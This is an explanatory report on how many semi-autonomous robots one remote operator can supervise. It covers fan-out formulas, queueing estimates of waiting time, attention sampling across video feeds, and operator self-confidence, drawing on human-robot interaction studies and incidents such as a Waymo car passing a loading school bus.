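# How Many Robots One Person Can Supervise, and How Well Operators Judge Their Own Limit

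## What an operator of several robots does

An operator remotely supervises several mostly self-driving robots and steps in when one needs help. Delivery firms supervise pavement robots this way, and hospitals, warehouses and search-and-rescue teams run robot fleets similarly. Driverless cars also count as robots here, and their makers have published much of the detail on procedure. The ratio of operators to robots is written 1:N, where N is the number of robots one operator supervises at a time. A higher N lowers the labour cost per robot but makes it more likely that a robot in trouble will have to wait. Choosing N therefore requires knowing how operators spend their time.

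An operator might be watching two delivery robots on one screen, each sending a continuous stream of video and status data. One robot has stalled at a kerb ramp. The other is rolling towards a road crossing and will reach it in about fifteen seconds. Neither situation is unusual. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, notes that calls for human help cluster at crossings, construction zones and sudden obstacles. A stalled robot can still cause harm. According to FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot*, the University of Pittsburgh paused tests of Starship Technologies' delivery robots after a student in a wheelchair said one had trapped her in a kerb ramp. The operator has to deal with the stalled robot and also find out what happens at the crossing.

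### The supervision cycle

An operator of several robots works in a loop: watch, notice, understand, decide, act, confirm, and return to the other robots. Some models use fewer stages. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) groups human information processing into sensing, planning and acting. The longer list is more useful for setting the ratio of robots to operators, because an operator can fail in a different way at each step.

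Watching several robots means checking each one's feed often enough to know what it is doing. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on supervising drones, describes operators who switch between single aircraft and the whole mission, often across separate camera views, data panels and maps. Even a hard-working operator can miss something, because while reading a stalled robot's status panel they are not watching another robot at a crossing.

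To notice a problem, the operator must register that something has changed and that it matters. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026), a study of where operators look while watching two robots, lists four influences on the next glance: how much a thing stands out, how likely an event seems there, how much it is worth seeing, and how much effort it takes to look. A stalled robot stands out little, because its picture barely changes and for the first minute it looks just like a robot waiting for pedestrians to pass. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) lists two relevant hazards: attention tunnelling, in which a person fixes on one thing and loses track of the rest, and change blindness, in which a person misses a change in plain view.

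The operator then has to work out what caused the problem. A wheel may have caught on the kerb, a pedestrian may be standing just out of shot, or the software may have classified a shadow as an obstacle. The operator sees only what the camera shows, hears little or nothing, and cannot feel the slope. Mutzenich and colleagues describe a case from a 2002 robot rescue competition in which an operator turned the robot's camera ninety degrees to inspect something, forgot to centre it again, and drove the robot into the crowd, believing the camera faced forward.

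The operator then decides whether to intervene and how. An intervention is any action that changes what a robot does, from approving a plan to steering. Sometimes it is better to leave the robot alone. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) cites search-and-rescue trials in which some interventions helped robots over difficult ground while others were unnecessary or did harm. With two robots, the operator must also choose which to deal with first. If the operator clears the ramp first, the other robot's software has to handle the crossing.

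An operator's understanding and decisions can affect safety, as a case from Austin, Texas, shows. On 12 January 2026 an unoccupied Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent its remote staff the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. There was no crash. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary notice from the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives this account but does not yet give a cause, so it is unclear whether the agent misread the picture, misread the question or pressed the wrong key.

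Even after a sound decision, an operator with several robots can send a command to the wrong one, or send one that is ambiguous. *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control* (2026) describes a person supervising several robot arms who looks at an object and tells the system to move "this" to a bin, without specifying the object or the arm. A command can also arrive too late. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, warns that a slow connection may leave staff advising on a scene that has already changed. For short pieces of advice, though, the network probably adds less delay than the person does. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median one-way transmission time at about 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad, whereas a person needs seconds to look at a scene and answer.

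To confirm that the robot has recovered, the operator stays with it until it is clearly on its way. Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025) include this step in *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, where the operator watches the vehicle drive on after a stop before ending the connection. An operator who leaves too early may miss a second stall three metres on, but staying too long keeps the other robot waiting. If an operator tells a vehicle to drive through a space where its sensors had detected an object, the software may ignore that object from then on. Shi and colleagues therefore treat continuous monitoring as mandatory after such an intervention until the vehicle is back within the conditions its designers planned for.

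When the operator returns to the right-hand feed, the scene has changed. The second robot may be across the road or stopped in the middle of it, and the operator has to work out which. A log of the minutes spent on the stalled robot would not include the time this takes.

### Continuous monitoring and alert response

The operator with two feeds monitors continuously and is responsible for noticing trouble. Many fleets instead work by alert response, in which a person attends to a robot only after the software detects a difficulty and sends a request. Waymo's agents do not watch any vehicle or set of vehicles. A free agent takes a request from a shared pool, answers it and goes back to the pool. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, has a similar arrangement, described in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), one of seven company letters that Senator Markey received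 after writing to the industry. Tesla's staff, according to its letter, watch a queue of requests and connect to a car only when software assigns it to them. Zoox falls between the two approaches, since its staff monitor the fleet but give guidance only on request.

With alert response, the operator no longer does the first two steps of the cycle, which frees a great deal of attention. But the operator then arrives without having seen the preceding minutes. Mutzenich and colleagues call this "dropping in" and expect it to slow understanding, especially when the request does not give a cause. A robot also sends no request if its software doesn't detect a problem, so when nobody is watching, the problem goes unnoticed until a passer-by complains or something breaks.

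Continuous monitoring closes that gap only if the operator knows what to look for and what to do when they find it. For this reason, Shi and colleagues do not treat monitoring as a separate kind of work.

Wolf and colleagues divide the work between a fleet manager, who surveys many vehicles, and a remote operator, who deals with one vehicle at a time. They cite an argument by Dix and others that nobody can do both at once, because working out what is happening in a single scene takes too much mental effort. But they allow that one person might hold both roles in a small fleet. The operator with two feeds holds both, and stops overseeing whenever one robot needs close attention.

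### Remote assistance and remote driving

Interventions also differ in how much of the work the person does. In remote assistance, the operator supplies information or advice and the robot acts on it. In remote driving, the operator controls the robot's movement directly in real time. Both terms come from a standard by SAE International, an engineering standards body. Shi and colleagues distinguish them more sharply by where the human input enters the vehicle's software. Input that helps the software interpret a scene or plan a path is assistance, while input that goes straight to the steering, throttle or brakes is driving. The distinction does not depend on the equipment the operator uses. For example, an operator might turn a steering wheel to show that a dark patch on the road is safe to cross. If the software uses that movement only as information about the patch, the operator has given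 assistance.

Companies differ in how much control they give operators. Motional's staff approve a plan that the vehicle proposes or suggest another, and the vehicle checks its surroundings again before it moves. Aurora's staff cannot drive its trucks. Tesla lets operators take direct control as a last resort, but only at 2 miles per hour or less, and they may then go no faster than 10.

The companies argue that assistance is the safer arrangement because the vehicle can reject bad advice. Markey's office doubts this and cites the school bus incident. The incident shows a weakness in the vehicle's check, although a single case cannot show how often the check fails. A vehicle sends a request when its software cannot determine something about the scene, so it is least able to catch a wrong answer to that request.

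Because of these differences, no single ratio suits every operation. Remote driving takes the operator's whole attention, so while it lasts the ratio is in effect 1:1 and the operator's other robots go unsupervised. Approving a plan, by contrast, may take a few seconds. Wolf and colleagues therefore base staffing on fleet size, how often vehicles come to a protective stop, and what it takes to get them moving again. Fan-out, the usual estimate of how many robots one operator can keep working, compares the time a robot can run acceptably alone (neglect time) with the time an operator needs to put it right (interaction time), and it differs for the same robot under different duties. Waymo's figures for February 2026, about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, work out to about 43 vehicles per agent, but no agent has to watch 43 vehicles, so the ratio does not apply to a team that monitors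 continuously.

### Workload, situation awareness, trust and self-confidence

Workload is the demand a task makes on a person relative to that person's capacity. Two stalled robots may be light work for a rested operator but too much for the same operator at the end of a night shift. Very low workload also causes problems. Mutzenich and colleagues point out that an operator who gets few requests in a shift may become less vigilant.

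Situation awareness is knowing what each robot is doing, what that means and what will happen next. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley calls these three levels perception, comprehension and projection. An operator has all three if they see the robot at the kerb, realise that a parked bicycle is blocking it, and expect it to stay there until someone finds another path. The same operator can have excellent awareness of that robot and none of the one at the crossing.

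Trust is an operator's belief that the robot will do its part. An operator might look away from a road crossing, for example, because the robot has always stopped for traffic. Self-confidence is the operator's belief in their own ability to do the task, as when someone accepts a third robot because they expect to spot any trouble in time. The two can look identical to an observer because both lead operators to check a feed less often. An operator with misplaced trust needs better information about how the robot fails, while one with misplaced self-confidence needs feedback on their own performance.

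### Watching, serving and believing

The number of robots one person can handle has at least three meanings. It may be the number a person can watch and still notice a problem that no alert has flagged. It may be the number whose requests a person can serve without keeping any robot waiting too long. Or it may be the number a person believes they can manage.

Suppose twelve robots each send one request an hour and each request takes a minute. Handling the requests takes the operator twelve minutes of the hour, though two can arrive together and leave one robot waiting. Watching all twelve feeds for silent faults takes the entire hour, and the operator may still miss some. If a manager asks whether twelve robots are manageable, the operator could honestly say yes with only the requests in mind, and the manager could wrongly assume the answer also covers the feeds.

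Operators' beliefs about their own performance need separate measures, because these beliefs can be wrong in two ways. Bias is the average gap between predicted and actual performance, and a positive bias means overconfidence. An operator who expects to answer nine out of ten requests in time, but answers seven, has overestimated by two. Discrimination is how well self-judgements separate better performers, or better moments, from worse ones. An operator who feels less confident during the evening rush, and does perform worse then, shows good discrimination over time.

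A crew's predictions can be too high on average and still rank the operators correctly, or be right on average and rank them wrongly. For example, three operators on a morning shift might predict that they will answer nine, eight and seven requests out of ten in time, and then manage seven, six and five. Their bias is plus two, but their predictions rank them correctly. Three operators on the evening shift might predict seven, six and five and manage five, six and seven. Their average bias is zero, but a supervisor who gave the most robots to the most confident operator would be giving them to the weakest. Subtracting two from every prediction would correct the morning crew's errors, but adding or subtracting a fixed number would not correct the evening crew's.

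## Calculating how many robots one person can serve

Calculating fan-out takes only two figures, neglect time and interaction time. Suppose a delivery robot runs for an average of 90 seconds before it needs help (neglect time), and the operator then spends an average of 15 seconds helping it (interaction time). By the standard formula, that operator can serve seven robots. But the formula uses only averages, and several robots can need help at once. With the same averages and realistic timing, most requests have to wait when one operator serves seven robots.

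### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, began with the share of an operator's time that a single robot takes up, which they called robot attention demand. The robot in the example runs for 90 seconds and then takes 15 seconds of attention, so its full cycle lasts 105 seconds and its attention demand is 15 ÷ 105, or one seventh. If one robot takes a seventh of a person's time, seven robots take all of it. Fan-out is therefore one divided by attention demand:

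fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, explain the same result by counting how many interactions fit into the time one robot can run alone. Six interactions of 15 seconds fit into 90 seconds, so the operator can serve six other robots and return just as the first needs help again. The "plus one" in the formula is that first robot.

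A slightly different version appeared a year after the original. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, divide activity time by interaction time, where activity time is how long a robot makes useful progress after a command. The two versions agree only if the robot keeps working while the operator deals with it. To allow for other cases, Olsen and Wood introduce an overlap, O, the fraction of the interaction during which the robot is also active:

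activity time = O × interaction time + neglect time

If the delivery robot keeps rolling while the operator redirects it, O is 1, activity time is 105 seconds and fan-out is seven. If it stands at the kerb meanwhile, O is 0, activity time is 90 seconds and fan-out is six. The operator still has seven robots in rotation, but at any moment one of them is standing still, and this version of fan-out counts only the robots at work.

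Cars and factory robots are at opposite ends of the range of fan-out. A car moves almost the whole time its driver is steering, so the overlap is nearly complete. But its fan-out is only about one, because the driver can't neglect the steering for long. A factory robot does nothing useful while someone sets it up, but it then runs for days or months, so its fan-out is very high.

### Measuring the times

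Neglect time depends on the level of performance that the person setting the ratio will accept. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot's effectiveness as falling the longer it goes without attention, and neglect time is how long it takes to fall below a chosen minimum. It falls sooner when there are more obstacles. A lower minimum makes neglect time longer, so a manager who tolerates slower progress gets a higher fan-out from the same robots. Slowing the robots down also lengthens neglect time, because a slow robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. When Olsen and Wood cut the speed of one type of simulated robot from 15 to 3 on their scale, average fan-out rose from 1.62 to 4.44, although the robots were no more capable.

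Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by testing the robot alone: they put it in a random place, gave it a random goal, and timed it until it arrived or got stuck. Video of people using the robots showed why the resulting figures were consistently too high. Users redirected the robot when they saw a dead end coming, and gave it shorter tasks than it could have managed because they did not trust it to work out small problems. The test also took no account of how far the robot's activity overlapped with the user's attention. Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, which they measured from each command until the robot stopped making progress or received another command. This fitted their formula better, but it depends on the users as well as the robot, so a more nervous group would produce a shorter activity time with the same robot.

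Interaction time is harder to measure because operators spend most of it thinking, and a log of mouse clicks records little more than the final command.

Crandall and colleagues got round this by giving people something else to do. In their main experiment, a student guided a simulated robot through a maze for as long as they liked, then clicked a button to leave it. The software kept the robot out of reach for a set period while the student did two-digit sums or guided a second robot. This period was between 10 and 60 seconds for robots following a list of waypoints, and between 5 and 30 seconds for robots that needed an instruction at each junction. The researchers could then measure how far a robot's performance fell during an absence of known length, and how long the student took to bring it back to its peak. They scored performance from moment to moment as how much closer the robot had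 got to its goal, compared with the most it could have gained at top speed.

Forty students completed 120 ten-minute sessions. After 30 seconds of neglect, the waypoint robots were still working at about 40 per cent of capacity, while the robots that needed direction at each junction had almost stopped making progress. The method yields both inputs to the formula without a separate experiment for every team size. It also includes some of the time people need to reorient themselves, since they always return to the robot from another task. But returning from arithmetic may be easier or harder than returning from a robot stuck at a crossing, and Crandall and colleagues did not compare the effects of different secondary tasks.

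Researchers can also measure fan-out directly. One method is to add robots until the team's performance stops improving, which requires many trials at each team size. Olsen and Wood mostly used a quicker method. They gave each person 18 simulated robots, far more than anyone could use, and counted how many were active on average. They divided activity time by this average to estimate interaction time, and called the result "interaction effort" because they did not claim it was an exact duration.

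An estimate obtained this way satisfies the formula automatically, so it cannot be used to check the formula. Olsen and Wood therefore tested the formula's prediction that robots of different ability should all produce the same interaction effort if they share one interface. They had eight people race to find targets in mazes, and offered cash prizes because earlier paid volunteers had not tried very hard. The simplest robots stopped at every obstacle, a better type bounced off obstacles, and the best planned a path around those within sensor range. Average fan-out was 1.46, 2.94 and 5.11 respectively, but interaction effort stayed close to 3 for all three types, with no statistically significant difference.

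The result held less well elsewhere. On a smaller display that required scrolling, the simplest robots took distinctly more effort than the others, and their fan-out was barely above one. Their operators spent nearly all their time entering commands and very little planning. In the speed test, interaction effort rose from 2.53 to 3.51 as fan-out went from 1.62 to 4.44, which Olsen and Wood attributed to the extra work of monitoring more robots and regaining the context of each. So interaction time partly depends on the number of robots, although the formula treats it as fixed. An interaction that takes 15 seconds with two robots will probably take longer with seven.

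### Adding the time robots spend waiting

In the basic formula, a robot gets help as soon as it needs it. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) adds the delays that occur in practice. People solve complex problems one at a time, so a drone that needs a new route must wait in a queue while the operator replans another drone's route. A drone also waits if the operator has not noticed that it needs help. Once the operator turns to it, it still waits while they work out the problem and send a solution.

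Their equation is:

FO = NT ÷ (IT(WTI) + WT) + 1

FO is fan-out, NT is neglect time and IT is interaction time. WTI is the wait during the interaction, and it is in brackets because interaction time already includes it, not because the two are multiplied. WT is the total time spent waiting in the queue and waiting for the operator to notice a problem. If the robots in the example wait an average of 15 seconds before the operator attends to them, the denominator doubles to 30 seconds and fan-out drops from seven to four.

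Switching between vehicles causes a further delay because the operator needs time to understand the new problem. Cummings and Mitchell count this delay as part of the wait during the interaction. They could not measure it separately because their software recorded which drone an operator had selected, but not when the operator had understood its situation.

To estimate the waits, they had 12 people supervise four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences. The drones flew themselves, and the operators replanned routes and, in most versions, armed and fired the weapons. Each person used one of four levels of decision support, from a text table to software that armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Everyone completed an easier and a harder half-hour session.

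In the harder session, adding the waits lowered estimated capacity by 36 per cent with the most automated decision support and by up to 67 per cent with the other versions. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of the waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. People did worst with software that showed upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. They became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and neglected the drones, and long queues built up late in the session.

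The percentages are rough because only three people worked at each level of support. Still, faster interventions would have removed only a small part of the delay, since for most of the waiting time nobody had started to intervene. Where operators have to find problems themselves, an estimate of how many robots one person can serve will be too high if it includes interaction time and queues but leaves out the time before operators notice a problem.

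### When robots need help at random moments

One operator can serve seven robots with no waiting or idle time only if a new robot needs help every 15 seconds and each interaction takes exactly 15 seconds. In practice, requests arrive irregularly, sometimes several at once and sometimes none. *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* points out that under alert response, the requests form a queue and the operator is the server. Standard queueing theory then gives the waiting times.

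Suppose each robot runs for a random time averaging 90 seconds and then sends a request. The operator notices at once, takes requests in order, and spends a random time averaging 15 seconds on each. Both times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones rare. About one interaction in twenty lasts more than 45 seconds. The distribution is also memoryless, which means a robot that has run for two minutes is no more likely to need help in the next second than one that has just started. The queue cannot grow without limit because the number of robots is finite and a waiting robot does not send another request.

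The calculation starts with no robots and adds them one at a time. R(n) is the average number of seconds from a request to the end of the interaction when there are n robots. X(n) is the number of requests the operator completes per second. Q(n) is the average number of robots waiting or receiving help. Q(0) is zero, and for each added robot:

R(n) = 15 × (1 + Q(n − 1))

X(n) = n ÷ (90 + R(n))

Q(n) = X(n) × R(n)

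The first line holds because the queue a robot joins is, on average, as long as the one the other robots would form without it. Each robot ahead of it adds an average of 15 seconds to its wait. This includes the robot the operator is already helping, because with an exponential distribution the average remaining time is still 15 seconds, however long the help has already taken. The second line divides the number of robots by the length of a full cycle, which is 90 seconds of running plus the time spent waiting and getting help. The third line multiplies the rate at which robots join the queue by how long each one stays in it.

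For one robot, R is 15 seconds, X is 1 ÷ 105 and Q is 0.143. For two, R is 15 × 1.143, or 17.1 seconds, X is 2 ÷ 107.1, or 0.0187, and Q is 0.32. The operator's utilisation is 15 × X(n), or 28 per cent with two robots. The average wait before help begins is R(n) − 15, or about 2 seconds. The chance that the operator is busy when a request arrives equals the utilisation with one robot fewer, here 14 per cent. Repeating these steps gives the other rows of the table below. The last column counts robots that are running or receiving help, as in a fan-out with complete overlap.

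| Robots assigned | Utilisation | Requests that find the operator busy | Average wait | Robots at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 14% | 2 s | 2.0 |
| 4 | 53% | 41% | 8 s | 3.7 |
| 7 | 81% | 74% | 24 s | 5.7 |
| 10 | 96% | 92% | 52 s | 6.7 |

With seven robots, the number the formula gives, about three in four requests have to wait. Those requests wait about 32 seconds on average; the 24-second average also includes requests the operator answers at once. The operator is idle for almost a fifth of the time, but requests bunch together, so queues still form. A manager who sees an operator resting between requests therefore cannot conclude that there is room for another robot.

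The right number depends on how long a robot can safely wait. If the average wait must stay under 10 seconds, the limit is four robots, because a fifth raises it to about 12. A robot parked at the edge of a wide pavement might wait a minute without harm, but one stopped in a road could need help sooner than an operator with four robots can reliably provide it. High utilisation is a separate concern. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance deteriorated above 70 per cent utilisation, a level this operator passes with the sixth robot.

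In the last column, the average number of robots at work rises towards the formula's fan-out of seven as robots are added, but never reaches it. A test with a large surplus of robots, like the one with 18 in a maze, can find a fan-out close to the formula's because another robot is nearly always waiting, so the operator is hardly ever idle. An operator assigned only seven robots on the basis of such a test would have fewer than seven working on average.

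The result of the wait-time equation also depends on how many robots the operator had when the waits were measured. In the queue example, the 8-second wait with four robots gives a fan-out of 90 ÷ (15 + 8.1) + 1, or 4.9. The 24-second wait with seven gives 3.3, although the robots and the operator are the same. The reductions that Cummings and Mitchell report come from teams of four and might have been larger with six. A sensible way to use the equation is to find the team size at which the result matches the number of robots assigned, which in this example is between four and five.

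The equation also counts the time a robot waits in the queue as time the operator spends on it, even though the operator is helping another robot. Its result is therefore better read as a limit that falls as delays grow than as a measure of the operator's working time. Cummings and Mitchell offer it as a cautious upper limit rather than an exact prediction.

### Robots that depend on each other

The formula and the queue both assume that the robots are independent. Crandall and colleagues define independence strictly, to mean that no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. Delivery robots in different streets come close to meeting this definition, but hospital robots that share a lift do not, because one that stalls in the doorway holds up the rest.

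Coordination demand is the time an operator spends fitting robots' actions together, beyond what each robot would need alone. When two delivery robots meet on a narrow pavement, the operator may have to hold one back while guiding the other past. If this adds an average of 10 seconds to every interaction in the example, interaction time rises to 25 seconds and fan-out falls from 7 to 4.6. The extra time may also grow faster than the team, because two robots make only one pair that can get in each other's way, while four make six pairs and seven make 21.

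Dependence can also make the operator's job easier. Crandall and colleagues measured neglect and interaction times with 13 people and used them to predict how quickly 24 other people, each with three robots, would find nine goals. Any robot could collect any goal. In the more complicated mazes, people whose robots needed frequent direction finished much faster than predicted. They stationed the robots in different areas, waited for a goal to appear near one of them, and ignored the others. The predictions still ranked the combinations of robots almost correctly, so they remained useful for choosing between team designs.

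Sometimes the task itself leaves no room for more robots. When Olsen and Wood started all their robots in one corner of a maze, fan-out was low because the robots crowded each other. It rose when the researchers spread them around the edge. Similar crowding might occur in a hospital with a single lift, where better autonomy or a better interface would raise the calculated fan-out without increasing deliveries.

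### Other assumptions

The basic formula applies to identical robots. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check that each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to serve all the others. Seven robots like those in the example just pass, since six interactions of 15 seconds take 90 seconds. If a robot that needs 30 seconds of help replaces one of them, each of the other six must wait 105 seconds while the operator serves its teammates, and the team fails. Averaging across the fleet would hide some of these failures, because a few robots that need a lot of help can use up the time that the others leave free.

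The formula also leaves out the time it takes to switch attention, unless the measured interaction time includes it. Five extra seconds per visit would cut fan-out in the example from 7 to 5.5.

Another assumption is that the operator deals with robots one at a time. An operator who can send a whole group to a new area with one command spends far less time on each robot. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) extends fan-out to such groups, which earlier models did not cover. Perkins reports that group commands are necessary for controlling large numbers of robots but reduce the operator's ability to observe and direct individual ones. A high fan-out achieved through group commands therefore helps little if the usual problem is a single robot stuck on a kerb.

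### Whether fan-out is too high or too low

Researchers disagree about whether the formula's estimate is too high or too low. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested the two most common fan-out models in a user study for *Fan-Out Revisited* and found that both overestimate. Mau (2007) seems to reach the opposite conclusion in a Carnegie Mellon University master's thesis, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*. According to Mau, the largest team a person can manage is always at least equal to fan-out, so fan-out is a lower bound and not the upper bound it was supposed to be.

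Perkins and colleagues trace the overestimate to neglect time, which combines how long the robot can manage alone with how long the human thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on how many robots one person can serve, which they call potential fan-out. Actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the human's estimate becomes less accurate. This explains Olsen and Wood's observation, from videos two decades earlier, that users stepped in before the robots needed them.

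The example shows how the gap might work, though it uses simple arithmetic, not the paper's model. Suppose the robots can run for 90 seconds but the operator believes they are safe for only 45. The operator returns to each one after 45 seconds and has time for 45 ÷ 15 + 1, or four robots. Now suppose the operator is responsible for seven robots and believes they are safe for 135 seconds. Each robot then stands idle for 45 seconds in every 150-second cycle, and on average fewer than five of the seven are working. Too little or too much trust reduces how many robots the operator can keep working, and better robots would not help in either case unless the operator's estimate also changed. Perkins likewise reports that, across three experiments, the number of robots a person could handle depended on how well the operator's attention matched the robots' ability, not on autonomy alone.

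Mau's result starts from a different count, set out in an earlier conference paper, *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control* (Mau and Dolan, 2006). Mau and Dolan simulated 25 robots and counted how many a single operator could finish helping within one neglect time of 180 units. Interactions were short, medium or long, averaging 5, 25 and 45 units. Dividing 180 by the overall average interaction time of 25 units predicts 7.2 robots. The simulated count was 6.60 when the operator took requests in order of arrival and 11.06 when a scheduling rule put short jobs first.

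The scheduling rule raises the count because the operator does the short jobs first and leaves the long ones for later, a drawback that Mau and Dolan acknowledge. The total amount of work stays the same. If each of the 25 robots needs 25 units of attention on average, together they need 625 units, and the operator has 180. In these simulations, beating the number predicted from the average also depended on the jobs having very different lengths. When Mau and Dolan made all the interactions close to 15 units long, most of the advantage disappeared. The average predicted 12 robots, while the operator could serve 11.55 using the scheduling rule and 10.88 taking requests in order.

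The simulated operator also had none of the failings that Perkins and colleagues studied. It followed the recommended order every time. Each robot supplied an accurate estimate of how long its problem would take, all problems were equally important, and switching between robots took no time. Under those conditions, only the order of the work matters, and a good schedule can take advantage of differences in job length. Real people also vary in when they return to a robot, and returning too early or too late only wastes time.

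So the two findings are compatible, because one concerns how large a team can be and the other how many robots a person keeps working. The example queue shows both results. A team of ten exceeds the fan-out of seven and gets more done than a team of seven, with an average of 6.7 robots working compared with 5.7. But the number working stays below seven, and the average wait more than doubles to 52 seconds. Someone surveying farmland with cheap robots might accept that. For robots that cross roads, the finding from *Fan-Out Revisited* is the safer guide, because it comes from people supervising robots and because a long job cannot always wait until the short ones are finished.

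## Dividing attention between two or more feeds

The queue calculation assumed that the operator learns of a problem as soon as it arises. Under continuous monitoring the operator has to find it, and in Cummings and Mitchell's drone trials most of the waiting came from problems nobody had noticed. Adding a second feed halves the time available for watching the first, and short events can begin and end while the operator is looking elsewhere. The operator also needs time to make sense of a feed after returning to it, and may return late if the other robot has a difficult problem.

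### Events between looks

People see fine detail only near the centre of their vision. Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003), in *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, review earlier research that puts the area a person can usefully take in without moving their eyes at 1 to 4 degrees. A thumb held at arm's length covers about 2 degrees. In one of the experiments they cite, people steering a marker on one display became less accurate, and slower to respond to events on another, once the displays were more than 6.4 degrees apart. Sudden movement at the edge of vision can still attract attention, but a robot that has stopped doesn't produce any.

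An operator therefore has to sample the feeds in turn. Suppose an event, such as a cyclist swerving around a robot, is visible for 6 seconds, and the operator looks at each of N feeds for 3 seconds in rotation. Each feed then goes unwatched for 3 × (N − 1) seconds between looks. With three feeds the gap is 6 seconds, so every event overlaps at least the edge of a look. With four feeds the gap is 9 seconds, and an event that starts in the first 3 seconds of that gap ends before the operator looks back. The full rotation takes 12 seconds, so the operator misses 3 ÷ 12, or a quarter, of events. For three or more feeds, the share missed is 1 − 3/N.

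Even three feeds may be too many, because a brief look at an event is not enough to recognise it. If recognition takes a full second of looking, an operator with three feeds misses two events in nine.

Switching also takes time. If the operator needs a second to reorient after each switch and notices nothing during that second, a rotation of three feeds takes 12 seconds instead of 9. The gap between useful looks at each feed is then 9 seconds, and the operator misses a quarter of events, the same as with four feeds and instant switching.

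Real operators do not rotate strictly. The opposite extreme is to pick a feed at random every 3 seconds, which sometimes means staying on the same one. A 6-second event then overlaps three looks, and the operator misses it if all three are at other feeds. With N feeds, the chance of that is (1 − 1/N)³, or one in eight for two feeds. The table compares the three patterns, counting an event as seen if any part of it overlaps a useful look.

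| Feeds | Missed in strict rotation | Missed if each switch costs 1 s | Missed if looks are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| 3 | 0% | 25% | 30% |
| 4 | 25% | 44% | 42% |
| 6 | 50% | 63% | 58% |
| 9 | 67% | 75% | 70% |

Checking feeds at random does worse than strict rotation because it leaves some long gaps between looks. But an operator can do better than strict rotation by looking more often at robots where events are more likely. Suppose one of four robots is at a busy crossing and accounts for 70 per cent of events. An operator who returns to that robot's feed after every look at another robot misses none of its events, because the gap is only 3 seconds. The operator looks at each of the other three robots once every 18 seconds, and so misses half of their events. In total, the operator misses 15 per cent of events, compared with 25 per cent in strict rotation.

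Models of how people watch instruments, which Wickens and colleagues trace to the 1960s, predict this kind of weighting. Experienced pilots came closer to the best pattern than less skilled participants. A new operator might therefore miss more than an experienced one watching the same feeds, because the new operator doesn't know where trouble is likely.

### Flying one drone and two drones

Wickens and colleagues also directly measured how much a second feed reduced performance. They had 36 student pilots each fly one mission with a single simulated drone and another with two. Each mission had ten legs, and each leg ended at a building where the pilot circled, zoomed in and answered a question about the tanks or helicopters nearby. On the way, the pilot searched the camera picture for a camouflaged bunker and watched four gauges for a needle drifting into the red. A gauge failure lasted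 about 30 seconds unless the pilot reported it. Each drone had its own monitor, joystick and keypad.

Twelve pilots steered by hand and got all their information by eye. Another twelve also steered by hand, but heard their instructions and an alarm when a gauge failed. The remaining twelve had an autopilot and no sound. The table shows how each group's results changed between one drone and two.

| Measure | Hand and eye | With sound | With autopilot |
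|---|---|---|---|
| Bunkers found | 57% → 40% | 45% → 28% | 92% → 79% |
| Gauge failures noticed | 85% → 73% | 92% → 98% | 93% → 83% |
| Time to notice a failure | 7.2 s → 10.9 s | 3.6 s → 3.9 s | 8.3 s → 11.2 s |
| Time to report on a building | 28.8 s → 29.1 s | 21.9 s → 26.9 s | 21.2 s → 25.6 s |

In the main job, pilots steered about as accurately with two drones as with one, and their reports on the buildings were not significantly slower or less accurate. All three groups did worse at searching for bunkers when they had two drones. Some bunkers never appeared on camera because the pilot had drifted off course, but pilots flying by hand and eye also missed more of those that did appear, finding 76 per cent with one drone and 52 per cent with two. Pilots with two drones also asked to see or hear their instructions again far more often. The drop in gauge failures noticed was statistically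 significant in the autopilot group but not in the hand-and-eye group.

A manager who counted only completed missions would have seen almost no decline in performance when the second drone was added. The same could happen with delivery robots if the company records arrivals but not the hazards operators missed on the way.

When both drones in the experiment needed attention at once, pilots usually took longer to finish the two jobs than the combined time for doing each separately. Wickens and colleagues attribute the extra time to switching back and forth, and suggest that finishing one job first might have been quicker. The extra time was greatest in the hand-and-eye group.

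They also infer that pilots switched between drones about every 3 seconds, because a second drone added roughly 3 seconds to the time taken to notice a failure by eye. But if pilots simply alternated between drones and noticed a failure as soon as they looked at the right one, an average added delay of 3 seconds would mean they watched each drone for about 12 seconds at a time. Half of the failures would occur on the drone they were already watching, and the rest would go unnoticed, on average, for half of each stay on the other drone. Pilots also had to search four windows on each screen, so the delay alone cannot establish how often they switched.

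### When one problem holds attention

An operator who spends 20 seconds working out why a robot has stalled at a kerb will miss any 6-second event on another feed that starts in the first 14 seconds. The operator would have caught many of these events by checking the feeds in a steady rotation, but people often stop rotating when they find a problem.

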